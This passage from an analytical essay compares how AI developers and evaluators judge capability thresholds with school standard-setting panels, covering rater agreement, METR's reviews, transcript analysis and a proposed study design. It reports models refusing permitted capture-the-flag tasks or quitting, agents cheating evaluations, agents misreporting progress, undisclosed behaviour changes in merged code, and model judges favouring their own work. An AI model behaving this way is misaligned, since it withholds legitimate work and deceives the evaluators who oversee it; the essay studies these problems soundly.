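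Running a model many times as a rater produces many verdicts, but they all share that model's tendencies, just as one strict panelist's judgments are all strict. A thousand verdicts from one model might provide little more information than one judge's opinion, and a small spread among them would show only that the model is consistent. The raters also belong to the family of systems whose contribution they were rating. They may have overrated it, and only a comparison with human raters working separately could rule that out.

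The change over time is more trustworthy than the level. If the raters were somewhat too generous in both February and August, the increase from under 1% to 26% would still be mostly real, as long as staff hadn't greatly changed what they write down. According to an Associated Press report carried by Boston 25 News, Anthropic wants other developers to publish similar figures using a public method, so that people can compare them over time and perhaps between companies. A public method would also let an outsider rate the same records and check the 26%.

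### OpenAI's research intern

OpenAI went further and declared that a system had reached a named level. In 2025 it set a goal of having an "automated research intern" by September 2026, and its *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that it had met the goal. By an intern, OpenAI means a system that can do clearly specified research work under a person's direction, including work that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

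This level description gives no success rate, so a system that finished one three-day task in twenty would arguably qualify, and so would one that finished nineteen. It doesn't limit how much direction the person may give or set a minimum for any one kind of work. OpenAI sorted its agents' output into six phases of research, from deciding what to work on to communicating results, and found that high-level planning was still a minimal share of that output. That weakness doesn't count against an "intern" who is given defined tasks, but it would matter a great deal for the fully automated researcher that OpenAI hopes to build by March 2028.

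Much of the evidence is about how heavily researchers use agents. By mid-August 2026, the median researcher was using more than $600 of AI computation a day at OpenAI's public prices, and the research organisation was running 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. Experiments per active experimenter were at their highest since OpenAI began counting in January 2025, although OpenAI notes that its computing power had also grown. Fewer researchers were asking for help in an internal support channel. Researchers presumably wouldn't use agents this much if the agents kept failing them, but none of these figures measures whether an agent can complete a task that would take a person three days.

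The evidence closest to a panel's judgment comes from what OpenAI calls an agentic classifier, an AI system that examines an agent's session and decides whether the agent did what the researcher wanted. OpenAI grouped tasks by how long a person would need to do them, and found that success rates generally rose from January to July in several groups. Over the last six months, people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person 4 to 8 hours.

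Those tasks would take a person one working day at most, while the definition extends to a few days. The intervention figure is also hard to interpret, because correcting a file name and supplying the idea that solves the problem each count as an intervention. Since the definition allows human direction, neither counts against the claim. A panel reading the sessions would have to decide how much help a successful intern may receive, and a level description should specify that beforehand.

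OpenAI measured success only on tasks whose actual outcome it could determine, and excluded uncertain sessions. The Massachusetts organisers made a similar choice when they removed uneven tests. If the classifier marked 60 of 100 sessions as successes, 20 as failures and 20 as uncertain, the published success rate would be 75%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 60% to 80%. Open-ended research is probably overrepresented among the uncertain sessions, because it is harder to tell whether it worked.

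Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an 'Automated Research Intern'* (2026) objects that OpenAI set the goal, wrote the definition, took the measurements and published the grade. That doesn't make the grade wrong, and OpenAI published its methods, calls its measurements preliminary and expects overall progress to lag behind them. It also wants companies to be required to track such progress publicly. But the claim rests on a single classifier that belongs to OpenAI, and the body of OpenAI's post gives no figure for how often that classifier agrees with a person who has read the same session.

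### Whether research is running twice as fast

Anthropic's handling of its own threshold is the best case for comparing judges, because outsiders examined the same question. The company's February 2026 risk report, which assessed the danger from automated research, relied partly on a survey of staff who used its models. METR (2026) reviewed that part of the report and found that it didn't adequately support its conclusion. In METR's view, the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk because of its sample size, coarse questions and framing. Earlier METR research had also shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. METR added that the argument overlooked the possibility that AI would substantially speed up research before fully automating it.

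Standard-setting specialists would recognise most of these complaints, which arise with small or poorly trained panels. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* also shows that outside review can change a document. METR wrote one version of the review about the report as it stood on April 27, 2026, and another that took account of changes it expected Anthropic to make, with an appendix on the differences.

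In a later and much larger exercise, from August 12 to October 29, METR worked with Anthropic's internal data on training, computing power and unreleased models, and interviewed staff. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), the main finding was that Anthropic was improving its models' ability at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025.

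For comparison, Anthropic's August risk report described research as significantly faster because of AI but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* cites an estimate from the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic's published document on the model's abilities and risks. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports what staff said about themselves in informal polls.

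| Judge and evidence | Estimated speed-up |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, August risk report | Significant, but less than 2 times |
| Anthropic, Opus 5.5 system card | At least 1.5 times |
| Anthropic, Haiku 5.5 system card | 1.7 times |
| METR, benchmark index including unreleased models | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| METR, overall judgment | About 2 times (range 1.3 to 3) |
| Anthropic staff, informal Slack polls | About 12 times |

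The staff polls are the least structured judgments in the table, and their figures are about six times METR's. Infobae reports that METR treated the polls as very weak evidence because people put little effort into their answers and one person's gain isn't the same as the whole company's. For example, a programmer who writes code 12 times faster may still have to wait for an experiment to finish.

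METR's figure of 1.9 is higher than the 1.7 in the Haiku 5.5 card because METR's sample included newer models that Anthropic hadn't released. In a school study, using a different set of completed tests can likewise move a cut score without any panelist changing their mind.

METR's overall range is sensibly wider than the statistical interval around the benchmark figure, because the interval can't cover doubts about the benchmarks themselves. The index is made up of tasks that are easy to check and may exaggerate the real improvement. Progress from 2023 to 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make any later period look fast. METR's range reflects one team's uncertainty, so it can't show how far independent judges would differ.

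The figures also measure different things. METR compared the pace of progress now with the pace before October 2025, whereas the August risk report compared research with and without AI. METR estimated, with a lot of uncertainty, that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration. If the pace has exactly doubled and 80% of the increase came from AI, the pace without that extra help would be 1.2 times the old one. Research would then be only about 1.7 times (2 ÷ 1.2) as fast as it would be without the extra help. Counting the help that AI already gave before October 2025 would raise the 1.7.

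Whether Anthropic has crossed its threshold may depend on which comparison the policy intends. Ajeya Cotra of METR, whom Mowshowitz quotes, thinks the "dramatic acceleration" threshold has already been crossed. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own but that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up research. In the same statement, which appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he promised a report on where the company stands against its policy. Two well-informed readers can accept the same estimate and still make different capability determinations, just as panelists can agree about an essay's quality but disagree about where Proficient begins. After reading both the public and private versions of the August risk report, METR concluded that the public one "overall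 understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

METR is more independent than any rater inside the company. It is funded by donations and takes no payment for its assessments, although AI companies have given it access to models and the computation to run them. It could not work blind, since anyone studying Anthropic's internal data would know whose it was. But Mowshowitz writes that METR's team hadn't expected substantial acceleration, so its conclusion is unlikely to reflect what it hoped or assumed beforehand.

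Readers have much less evidence than METR did. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. A table in the report shows which important evidence METR could and couldn't discuss. McCandlish defends the redactions because, he says, the details are commercially sensitive and would show other developers how to go faster. He accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check.

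METR acknowledges that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, even for the people who saw all of it. Its understanding of what might slow progress over the next 12 months changed several times during the assessment, and it has no confidence in its conclusion that nothing important will. The reports from the NAEP study show how each cut score moved from one round to the next. METR could publish similar information without revealing any secrets if each assessor recorded an estimate before and after the team discussed the evidence and the report gave both sets of numbers.

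Anthropic also plans to embed evaluators from several outside organisations, with access comparable to that of its internal risk assessment teams. If each organisation reaches its verdict before hearing the others', the organisations would resemble replicate panels, which do the same exercise separately so that the organisers can compare their results. None of the AI developers' determinations described here has used such panels.

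### Reading transcripts

Public institutes mostly test systems from outside, and they have plenty of transcripts. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) ran nine models from two developers on 71 "capture the flag" tasks, which are hacking exercises with a hidden string to find. Each model attempted each task ten times, producing 6,390 transcripts, many of them longer than 10,000 words. The newest model from each developer solved 55% of the tasks at least once. The team then read transcripts to check whether such figures could be trusted.

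Reviewers began with a sample of failed attempts at ten tasks and noted anything that looked like a fault in the test or in the team's setup of the agent. They then measured these apparent faults across more of the transcripts by counting messages and tool calls, searching for keywords, and having a second language model label individual messages.

The most serious problem involved a model labelled B4. In about 30% of its transcripts, nearly all of its messages were refusals, which it usually typed into the tool for submitting answers. It called that tool 60,000 times in 710 attempts. The pass rate counts these attempts as failures, although the model hadn't tried. A model that solves a task one time in ten when it tries has a 65% chance of at least one success in ten real attempts, but a 52% chance if it refuses in three of the ten. UK AISI concluded that it could not say whether B4 could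 solve tasks it had never attempted.

Other models declared the task impossible or asked the user for help, and then stopped using their tools. A pass rate would count all of this as inability, and a decision based on it that a model is below a capability threshold would repeat the mistake.

UK AISI published the details behind its verdict, so readers can check its summaries. UK AISI's shorter post, *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations*, attributes refusals in 10% of attempts to one agent and policy warnings in 30% to another. In the full case study, both figures are for the same model, B5. The error changes nothing important, but outside readers could not have found it from the verdict alone.

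Cheating causes errors in the other direction, because an agent that exploits a flaw in the test to pass looks more capable than it is. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) built AI tools that search transcripts for cheating, and used them to find and fix cases in its own evaluations. CAISI's *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations* recommends such tools particularly for agents that work for long periods, because their transcripts become too long for people to read. UK AISI's reviewers read only failures at first, so that sample could not have revealed cheating. The team did check that no transcript was so short that the model must have guessed the answer or the marking must have broken.

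In all of this, reviewers were looking for faults in a measurement. They didn't place transcripts in levels, so there was no level description. UK AISI had not settled what counted as an "issue". It might be anything that affects a claim about capability, or only a failure that would disappear with slightly more effort to help the model. A broken tool that no simple change could fix would be an issue under the first definition but not the second.

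UK AISI lists other weaknesses in its own study. The manual review needed a tighter protocol, with standard notes and a sampling plan that could put statistical limits on how common each problem was. The labelling model saw one message at a time, so it could not follow an agent's reasoning from one step to the next. The team accepted the model's labels as accurate to keep the results readable, but says validating them would have been better.

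The transcripts also show how hard it would be to hide a model's identity from judges. The case study's code names keep readers from identifying the models, but reviewers could learn to recognise each one by its style. Model A1 used idiomatic or emotional language in about 30% of its messages and began one message of resignation with "My dearest friend". More than three quarters of B5's commentary messages were empty. Removing the commentary would make the models harder to tell apart, but it would also remove the evidence that a model had given up. However, a judge who reads the commentary without the tool results may believe an agent that misreports its progress.

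Anthropic's monitoring of its own agents shows how few transcripts people can read. According to Mint, an automated system flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 of the highest-priority cases reach a human, or one in 2,000 of those flagged. This monitoring is meant to catch misbehaviour. If a developer used the same arrangement for capability determinations, people who read only the top-ranked transcripts couldn't estimate what the system had missed unless they also read a random sample of the rest. Range-finding avoids this problem by taking a few tests from every folder.

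UK AISI has since tried to make transcript review more systematic. With Meridian Labs it built Inspect Scout, an open-source tool for searching thousands of transcripts, and with CAISI and other evaluators it wrote a paper on how to use such tools. UK AISI's *A pipeline for transcript analysis using Inspect Scout* sets out seven steps. Reviewers first write down their question and read some transcripts by hand, then design an automated search. Later they check a subset of the search results against human labels. The institute advises that one annotator is enough for a factual label, such as whether the agent produced valid code, but that several may be necessary for a subjective one, such as whether an output was harmful, because people disagree and have biases. Judging whether an agent's work on a long task fits a described level of ability also requires a subjective label.

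## How far judges agree about the work of AI agents

Organisers need to know how often people give the same label to the same piece of an agent's work. In five studies from 2025 and 2026, two of them by METR, people judged complete pieces of AI work. For the *Research Update* (2025), METR staff reviewed code that an agent had written for two open-source software projects. In a larger follow-up, METR (2026) asked maintainers, the developers who decide which changes a project accepts, to review code from five models.

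In *GDPval*, an OpenAI benchmark with tasks from 44 occupations, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) asked professionals to compare AI deliverables with a human expert's. In *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) had evaluators judge whole freelance projects, such as video games and architectural designs. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the research questions of two unpublished papers and asked the papers' authors to grade the results.

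| Study | Work judged | Judges | Did judges know the source? | Verdict | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR, 2025 | 15 code changes (1.3 hours of human work on average) | METR staff | Yes | Fit to merge or not | Not reported |
| METR, 2026 | 296 AI code changes and 47 human ones | 4 maintainers, one per change | Not told | Accept or request changes | Not measured |
| Patwardhan and colleagues | 220 tasks (7 hours on average) | Professionals in the same field, three per deliverable | Not told | Better than, worse than or equal to a human's work | 70.8% |
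| Mazeika and colleagues | Freelance projects (28.9 hours on average) | Three evaluators per project | Yes | Acceptable to a client or not | 94.4% |
| Kirgis and colleagues | 2 research papers | One original author per paper | Yes | Score from 1 to 6 | Not measurable |

Judges could sometimes guess the source of the work without being told. Patwardhan and colleagues removed model names from the filenames, but Grok occasionally referred to itself as Grok, and Claude often wrote in the first person. In METR's follow-up, the human changes were already part of the public projects, so a maintainer might have recognised them.

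### Correcting agreement for chance

Percent agreement is the share of cases in which two judges give the same verdict. It rises when the judges rarely disagree with themselves about what to say: two people who reject 95% of everything at random will agree about 90% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance would produce.

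The machine-learning conference NeurIPS provides a good example. In 2014 and 2021 it had two committees review the same papers. According to Kirgis and colleagues, the committees disagreed about roughly a quarter of the decisions, and a rerun would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. Together these figures imply that each committee accepted about a quarter of the papers. For 200 papers, the decisions would look like this:

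| | Committee B accepts | Committee B rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Committee A accepts | 25 | 25 | 50 |
| Committee A rejects | 25 | 125 | 150 |
| Total | 50 | 150 | 200 |

The committees agreed on 150 papers, or 75%. If each had accepted a random quarter of the papers, both would have accepted 6.25% (0.25 × 0.25) and both would have rejected 56.25% (0.75 × 0.75), so chance agreement is 62.5%. Kappa is (0.75 − 0.625) / (1 − 0.625), or 0.33, which means the committees' agreement was a third of the way from chance to perfect.

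People wrote most of those papers, but the exercise is closer to replicate panels than any of the five studies, because two whole committees judged the same material separately. It also shows that two panels can accept the same share of the work and still disagree about which pieces to accept.

In a pairwise comparison, a judge says which of two pieces is better. This is often easier than deciding whether one piece is good enough, but the better piece may still not be good enough. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026) notes that comparing an AI deliverable with an expert's measures only relative quality, and that the expert's version may contain errors. Elo ratings, borrowed from chess, turn many such comparisons into a scale. In the Remote Labor Index, a 400-point difference means odds of 10 to 1 that the higher-rated system's work will be judged better. The ratings apply to systems, not to single pieces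 of work.

### Professionals comparing deliverables

Each comparison in GDPval took a professional more than an hour on average. GDPval scored a verdict as 1 if the professional preferred the model's work, 0 if they preferred the human's, and 0.5 for a tie. The agreement between two verdicts is 1 minus the difference between them, so a tie and a win count as half an agreement. A grader who called every pair a tie would therefore have at least 50% agreement with any other grader.

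Patwardhan and colleagues didn't report kappa, arguing that statistics of this kind apply less directly to ordered scores such as 0, 0.5 and 1. But kappa has a weighted version for ordered scores, and one standard weighting gives the same half credit that they used. To calculate weighted kappa, readers would need to know how often the professionals chose each verdict.

The published 70.8% agreement still allows a rough estimate of kappa. If the professionals chose the model's work half the time and never called a tie, chance agreement would be 50% and kappa would be 0.42. If all three verdicts were equally common, chance agreement would be 55.6% and kappa would be 0.34. Both estimates are close to the NeurIPS figure, but they don't fit every model because the 70.8% is an average over strong and weak ones. For a model whose work wins one time in ten, chance agreement would be 82%.

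Despite the low agreement, individual disagreements largely average out of the win rates in GDPval's main results, because the researchers collected three deliverables per model for each task and three verdicts on each deliverable, or 1,980 verdicts per model. But a preference that most professionals share, such as a liking for neat formatting, still affects a model's win rate.

### High agreement about bad work

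Mazeika and colleagues had three people independently judge whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work on each freelance project, and used the majority verdict. The evaluators had the human freelancer's version as a reference. They agreed 94.4% of the time, which the researchers call high reliability.

The paper reports 94.4% agreement among evaluators, but the best of the six AI agents completed only 2.5% of the projects. Two evaluators who each accepted a random 2.5% would agree about 95.1% of the time. Calculating how far the agreement exceeds chance requires individual acceptance rates, and the paper gives only majority verdicts. If 94.4% is the average agreement between pairs of evaluators, about 8.4% of the projects must have had split votes, because a two-to-one vote has two disagreeing pairs out of three. Averaged over the six agents, the majority accepted 1.75% of the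 work. Individual evaluators would then have accepted between 3.4% and 4.6%, and kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, would lie between 0.14 and 0.36.

When one evaluator accepted a project, a second would have accepted it between one time in six and two times in five. The researchers also audited AI work marked as successful. If they overturned some acceptances, a majority of evaluators originally accepted more work than the published rates show, and kappa would be higher.

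The evaluators' agreement resembles that in Pennsylvania's analytic judgment trial, where groups agreed closely about Apprentice because most of the borderline answers had the lowest possible score. The evaluators were probably right that most of the AI work was unacceptable, since nearly 18% of the deliverables had corrupted files and 36% were incomplete. But their agreement doesn't show much about how closely they would agree if half the projects were close to acceptable, as would happen near a capability threshold.

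The evaluators also compared pairs of AI deliverables and chose one of them or a tie. They agreed 56.9% of the time, against 33% if they had picked among the three options at random, and chose opposite winners 5.9% of the time. The 56.9% isn't directly comparable with GDPval's 70.8%, because GDPval gives half credit when only one judge calls a tie. If the 5.9% also refers to pairs of evaluators, then only one evaluator called a tie in the remaining 37.2% of cases, and half credit for those would raise agreement to 75.5%. This doesn't show that the freelance evaluators were better judges, because the two benchmarks used different comparisons.

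### Code that passes the tests but not the reviewers

METR's two studies compared automatic tests with human verdicts. In the first, an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 changes to real software, and 38% of its attempts passed the original programmers' tests. METR staff then reviewed one randomly chosen attempt at each of 15 tasks and would not have merged any of them into the project without further work.

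The reviewers looked for five kinds of fault: code that didn't work, too few tests, missing documentation, poor formatting and other weaknesses in quality. One fault was enough to fail a change, the same kind of veto that troubled NAEP's advisers. Some of the work would have looked much better under a compensatory rule. Where the code had passed the tests, the reviewers estimated that fixing the remaining faults would take an average of 26 minutes, compared with 1.3 hours for a person to do a task from the start.

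Only four of the 15 reviewed attempts had passed the tests, and reviewers found none of those four fit to merge. Even if half of all attempts that pass the tests were fit to merge, four in a row would be unfit about 6% of the time. The study therefore shows that passing the tests isn't enough, but it gives only a rough idea of how often the tests and the reviewers disagree.

In a much larger follow-up, METR asked maintainers of three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software problems, to review code changes that five models had written for it. The maintainers would not have merged about half of the changes that had passed the tests, even after METR allowed for inconsistency among the maintainers. On average, their acceptance rate was 24 percentage points below the test score.

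METR converts the difference into task length. Judged by the tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had an even chance of completing a task that takes a person 50 minutes, compared with 8 minutes when judged by the maintainers. METR warns that these estimates are unstable because most of the benchmark's tasks are of similar length.

METR didn't have two maintainers review the same change, so there is no direct measure of agreement. It did mix in 47 human changes that the projects had accepted years before, and the maintainers accepted only 68% of them. Most of the rest came close, since the maintainers rated the human changes as 90% of the way to acceptable on average. Reviewers seem to disagree mainly about how good a change must be to be accepted, not about which work is good.

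METR then divided every model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so a model at 34% gets an adjusted score of 50%. The 68% comes from 47 changes, so the true rate could easily be anywhere from 55% to 81%, which would put that model's adjusted score anywhere from 42% to 62%. METR's error margins don't include this uncertainty. The correction accounts for good work that maintainers wrongly reject, but not for bad work that they wrongly accept. Suppose 40% of a model's changes are good, and maintainers accept 68% of the good ones and 10% of the bad ones. They accept 33% in total, which METR's method would adjust to 49% instead of 40%.

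The models also faced harder conditions than the original programmers, because each model had only one attempt, while a person can revise a change after a reviewer comments on it. METR therefore doesn't claim that the models lacked the ability to satisfy a maintainer.

### When experts are wrong

Expert acceptance is evidence of quality but doesn't prove it. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) reports measurements of 30 fixes that coding agents wrote to make software faster and that projects had already merged. Eight made the software slower at one of the three workload sizes. The researchers also found that 14 changed the software's behaviour in a way the agent's description didn't mention. A reviewer who reads the code and the description but doesn't run the code could easily miss both problems.

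Acceptance may also reflect a project's habits more than the agent's performance. Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues (2026), in *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?*, studied 9,799 changes that agents had proposed and people had reviewed. Projects typically merged changes from the agents Codex and Cursor with very little discussion, while changes from Copilot and Devin more often went through a reviewer. The researchers conclude that acceptance rates alone don't measure how well an agent performs.

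The automatic tests make mistakes too. OpenAI points out that programmers write the tests in a code change to check that particular change, so the tests can reject a different solution that also works. METR found little of this in its own sample, where maintainers who reviewed changes that had failed the tests found valid work for only 1 of 27 problems. The rate of these errors depends on the benchmark, and experts who review only the changes that passed will miss them.

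### One judge for each research paper

Kirgis and colleagues gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 six days and $3,000 of model use to answer each research question. The judges had spent months on the same questions for their own papers, so they were unusually well qualified. They scored the agents' papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections, and rated their own confidence at 4 and 5 out of 5.

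The judges assessed long work thoroughly, but each paper received only one verdict, so no agreement statistic can be calculated. The judges knew that an AI had written the papers, had their own answers to compare them with, and were co-authors of the study. The researchers acknowledge the first two problems but say, plausibly, that the papers were bad enough for the verdicts to stand. Both papers also exceeded the conference's page limit, which would have disqualified them whatever a reviewer thought of the research.

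The method would be much less reliable for a paper that deserved a 3 or a 4. A judge who had worked on the question might prefer their own approach, or grade more harshly because a machine wrote the paper, and nobody would know. A second expert who hadn't worked on the question and didn't know whether a person or a machine wrote the paper would provide some protection.

The judges and researchers agreed more about the verdict than about the reasons for it. The lead researchers attribute the agents' failure partly to a lack of creativity. Some of their colleagues, looking at the same records, blamed poor reasoning or an early commitment to one idea. If a level description for AI researchers requires "creative problem solving", people who agree that the papers were poor could still assign different levels from the same evidence.

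### Language models as judges

Experts are expensive, so developers increasingly use language models to judge AI work. OpenAI built an automated grader from GPT-5 to imitate the judgments of GDPval's professionals. The grader agreed with a human expert 65.7% of the time, while two experts agreed with each other 70.8% of the time.

The 5-point gap between the experts and the grader is larger than it seems because much of both figures comes from chance. If chance agreement is 50%, the experts exceed it by 20.8 points and the grader by 15.7. If it is 55.6%, the experts exceed it by 15.2 points and the grader by 10.1. The grader therefore achieves about two thirds to three quarters of the experts' agreement above chance. It also couldn't reliably grade 12 of the 220 tasks, some because they required internet access. OpenAI still recommends grading by human experts.

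The grader did worst on work by OpenAI's strongest models. Some drop was expected, because experts also agree less about strong models, whose work is harder to tell from a person's. But the grader came closest to the experts' level of agreement on other companies' models, which suggests another problem. Patwardhan and colleagues connect it to earlier evidence that models often favour their own responses. An agreement rate can't confirm this, because it doesn't show whether the grader was too generous or too harsh. Comparing the win rates that the experts and the grader gave each model would show this.

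In the study by Kirgis and colleagues, AI reviewers found many of the same faults as the human experts but gave serious and minor faults about the same weight. The agents' own reviewer mostly returned "Weak Reject", a milder verdict than the experts', and one outside tool recommended accepting early drafts. Since both papers were bad, a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as accurate, so the study can't show whether the AI reviewers could recognise a good paper.

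Model judges do much better on narrow questions of fact. For *Process Evaluation for Agentic Systems*, Gritta, Paul and colleagues (2026) wrote checklists of yes-or-no questions for 20 research tasks, such as whether the agent had used a search tool to find a race calendar. A model judge read each transcript, some hundreds of thousands of words long, and answered the questions. It matched human annotators on 94% to 99% of the answers. Between about half and four fifths of the answers were yes, so chance agreement would be around 50% to 70%, and kappa would be roughly 0.9.

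An agent's work can score well on a checklist and still fail as a whole. One agent scored 97 out of 100 on the checklist for a task but gave the wrong answer, while another scored 84 and got it right. Mazeika and colleagues abandoned detailed checklists after trials because a deliverable could satisfy them and still fall below professional standards, particularly in design work. Organisers can get high agreement by asking judges smaller questions, but someone must still decide how to combine the answers into a judgement of the whole.

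*WorkFactory* (2026) includes a prompt for judging GDPval tasks that tells the model judge not to guess which system produced a submission or prefer one because of its position. Such instructions are not enough to make a judge fair. Organisers can test for position bias by showing the judge each pair twice, in opposite orders, and counting how often the winner changes. Model judges may also favour longer work. Organisers can check this by taking pairs that experts call ties and seeing whether the model tends to pick the longer submission.

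Error margins can hide these biases. One model in *WorkFactory* has a rating of 1612, with a 95% interval from 1594 to 1631. The researchers calculated the interval by resampling the tasks, so it reflects only the uncertainty from the choice of tasks. Using a different judge might change the rating by much more.

### Longer tasks and better work

Agreement might fall as tasks get longer, because judges have more to read and more faults to weigh. We can't tell from the published figures, since each averages over short and long tasks. Comparing the studies doesn't help either. The evaluators of freelance projects agreed more often than GDPval's professionals, on tasks about four times as long, but they were mostly rejecting obvious failures, and their study measured agreement differently.

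Mazeika and colleagues expect agreement about acceptability to fall as AI deliverables become more complex, and they suggest using more experienced evaluators and giving them more time. Their evaluators spent an average of 11.4 minutes judging each project, less than 1% of the 28.9 hours that the projects had taken people on average. The professionals who judged work in GDPval spent at least 14% of the time the work had taken. In eleven minutes, an evaluator can discover that a video is 8 seconds long when the client asked for 8 minutes, but can't check whether a competent-looking engineering design would work.

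There is better evidence that agreement falls as the work improves. In GDPval, experts agreed most about the least capable models. Judges will therefore probably agree less as a system approaches a threshold, even if the developer keeps the same judges and instructions.

### From agreement to a cut score

None of these figures can be converted into the standard error of a cut score, which can be small even when judges often disagree. On Massachusetts's grade 8 mathematics test, the standard error of the Advanced cut score was only half a point on a 50-point test. Yet if tests with the same score are alike, the votes in the folder near that cut score imply that two panelists would have agreed about a test only about 62% of the time. Chance agreement was 54%, so kappa was about 0.17, lower than either estimate for GDPval.

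Panelists can disagree about many individual tests and still set a precise cut score if there are enough panelists and the share of Advanced judgments rises steadily with the score. Even when panelists agree closely, another panel might set a different cut score, for example because it demands thorough documentation where the first accepted working code.

To calculate a cut score and its standard error from AI work, researchers would need each judge's classification of each piece, and a score for each piece that doesn't come from those judges. To check whether the result was repeatable, they would also need a second panel that worked separately. None of the five studies has all three. Patwardhan and colleagues had several professionals judge each deliverable, but the professionals compared it with a human's work rather than with a level description.

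The fairest comparison with education is between METR's 47 human-written changes and NAEP's 2007 writing samples, because in both cases new judges reviewed work that had already been classified. Maintainers accepted 68% of the changes, all of which their projects had previously accepted. NAEP's panelists rated grade 8 samples as Basic 58% of the time when the old cut scores had placed them at that level. These figures don't show that maintainers are more consistent than panelists, because the maintainers had only two verdicts to choose from and the panelists had four levels.

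## A body-of-work study for long agentic tasks

The design proposed below uses judges' classifications of whole pieces of work, scores that don't come from those judges, and a second panel. None of the five AI studies had all three. The numbers in the design are invented. Its capability threshold, which resembles OpenAI's "research intern," is that the AI system can do clearly specified research that would take a skilled researcher about three days.

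### The description, the tasks and the outputs

The organisers first turn the threshold into a level description. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a framework for settling claims about artificial general intelligence, includes a rubric for rating definitions that also works as a checklist here. A definition rates highly if other people could reproduce its test, if it states the standard or comparison group precisely, and if its authors fix the threshold in advance and record later changes. It should also say whether the system must work alone, though the rubric accepts either answer as long as it is explicit. OpenAI's definition of an intern allows human direction without saying how much. A fuller description might read:

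*Work at this level answers the question in the brief and supports the answer with experiments that another researcher could rerun. Nobody helped the system after it started. A supervising researcher could use the work after at most two hours of corrections. A wrong main result puts the work below this level, however good the rest is.*

The two-hour limit tells judges what borderline work looks like, and the last sentence tells them when one fault outweighs everything else.

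The organisers then choose about four research questions from different fields, each of which skilled researchers have already answered in about three days without publishing the answer. The tasks need checking before any agent tries them. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) found errors in 25 of the 50 tasks in a test where agents serve simulated airline customers. Nine tasks contradicted the policy that the agent had to follow, eight gave the simulated customer ambiguous instructions, and eight had database or grading errors. Across 13 agents, the average chance of completing a task five times in a row rose from 20.8% to 40.0% when the faulty tasks were removed. The search began with tasks that almost every agent failed, so it was less likely to find faults that made tasks too easy.

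In this study, each body of work is one run at one task. If judges saw five runs together, they might rate the system on its best run and overlook the other four. Judging runs separately also shows how much a system's work varies, and the level description can state what share of runs must reach the level.

Judges receive the final report, code and data, with a page of results from staff who reran the code. They don't receive the transcript, which would take far longer to read, could reveal which model did the work and might contain misleading claims about progress. Separate reviewers check the transcripts for cheating and technical faults before the panel meets.

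For each task, the organisers collect 24 outputs: eight from weaker AI systems, eight from stronger ones and eight from people, including experienced researchers and students. The human work is a check on the panel. If judges reject most of what the experienced researchers produced in three days, the description or the panel is probably too strict. All the people and AI systems should also receive a list of acceptable file formats, as the agents tested by Mazeika and colleagues did, so that judges can open the files.

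Hiding the source is harder, because judges can recognise a model by its style. Patwardhan and colleagues note that OpenAI's models often used em dashes. A common template for reports would help. Rewriting every output in one style would hide more, but it could repair or damage the work. After each classification, judges should guess whether a person or an AI system did the work. If they guess well, the organisers can check whether the judges held human and AI work to different standards.

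### Training and classifying

The judges are 24 specialists with no stake in any AI developer, split at random into two panels of 12 that don't communicate until both have finished. Each judge spends a few hours attempting one of the tasks, then ranks and classifies five practice outputs and discusses them with their panel.

Judges then work alone, classifying outputs in random order as at the threshold or below it. Each reads 12 of the 24, so every output gets six verdicts from each panel. After seeing the votes and discussing the most disputed outputs, they classify the same work again. For each panel, the organisers fit the logistic curve from the body-of-work method. Each judge classifies few outputs, so a mixed model is safer than a separate curve per judge.

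Most of the cost is reading time. At GDPval's rate of at least 14% of the original working time, an output representing three eight-hour days takes at least 3.4 hours to read, and each judge needs a working week to read the outputs for one task. That is almost 1,000 hours per task for all 24 judges, so four tasks would take about two years of one expert's working time. Eleven-minute judgments, like those in the Remote Labor Index, would take much less time, but judges couldn't tell in that time whether an experiment supported its conclusion.

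### Replacing the missing total score

A research report has no total score, but the organisers could create one by counting milestones. Before any agent runs, specialists would list perhaps 40 checkable steps, such as loading the data correctly or reproducing a known result, and each completed step would earn a point. Software can often check these steps, so the organisers could score a new system without a new panel.

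However, the steps rarely matter equally. An agent that mishandles the data at step 3 may still get credit for the other 39 steps, even though the later ones depend on that mistake, while an agent with a correct but unfinished analysis may score only 25. Judges who follow the level description will put the 39-point output below the threshold. A list of steps also covers only one route to the answer, so an agent that finds a better route loses points.

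The alternative is paired comparison, in which a statistical model turns judges' choices between two outputs into a single scale. The usual choice is the Bradley-Terry-Luce model:

P(A beats B) = e^(a − b) / (1 + e^(a − b))

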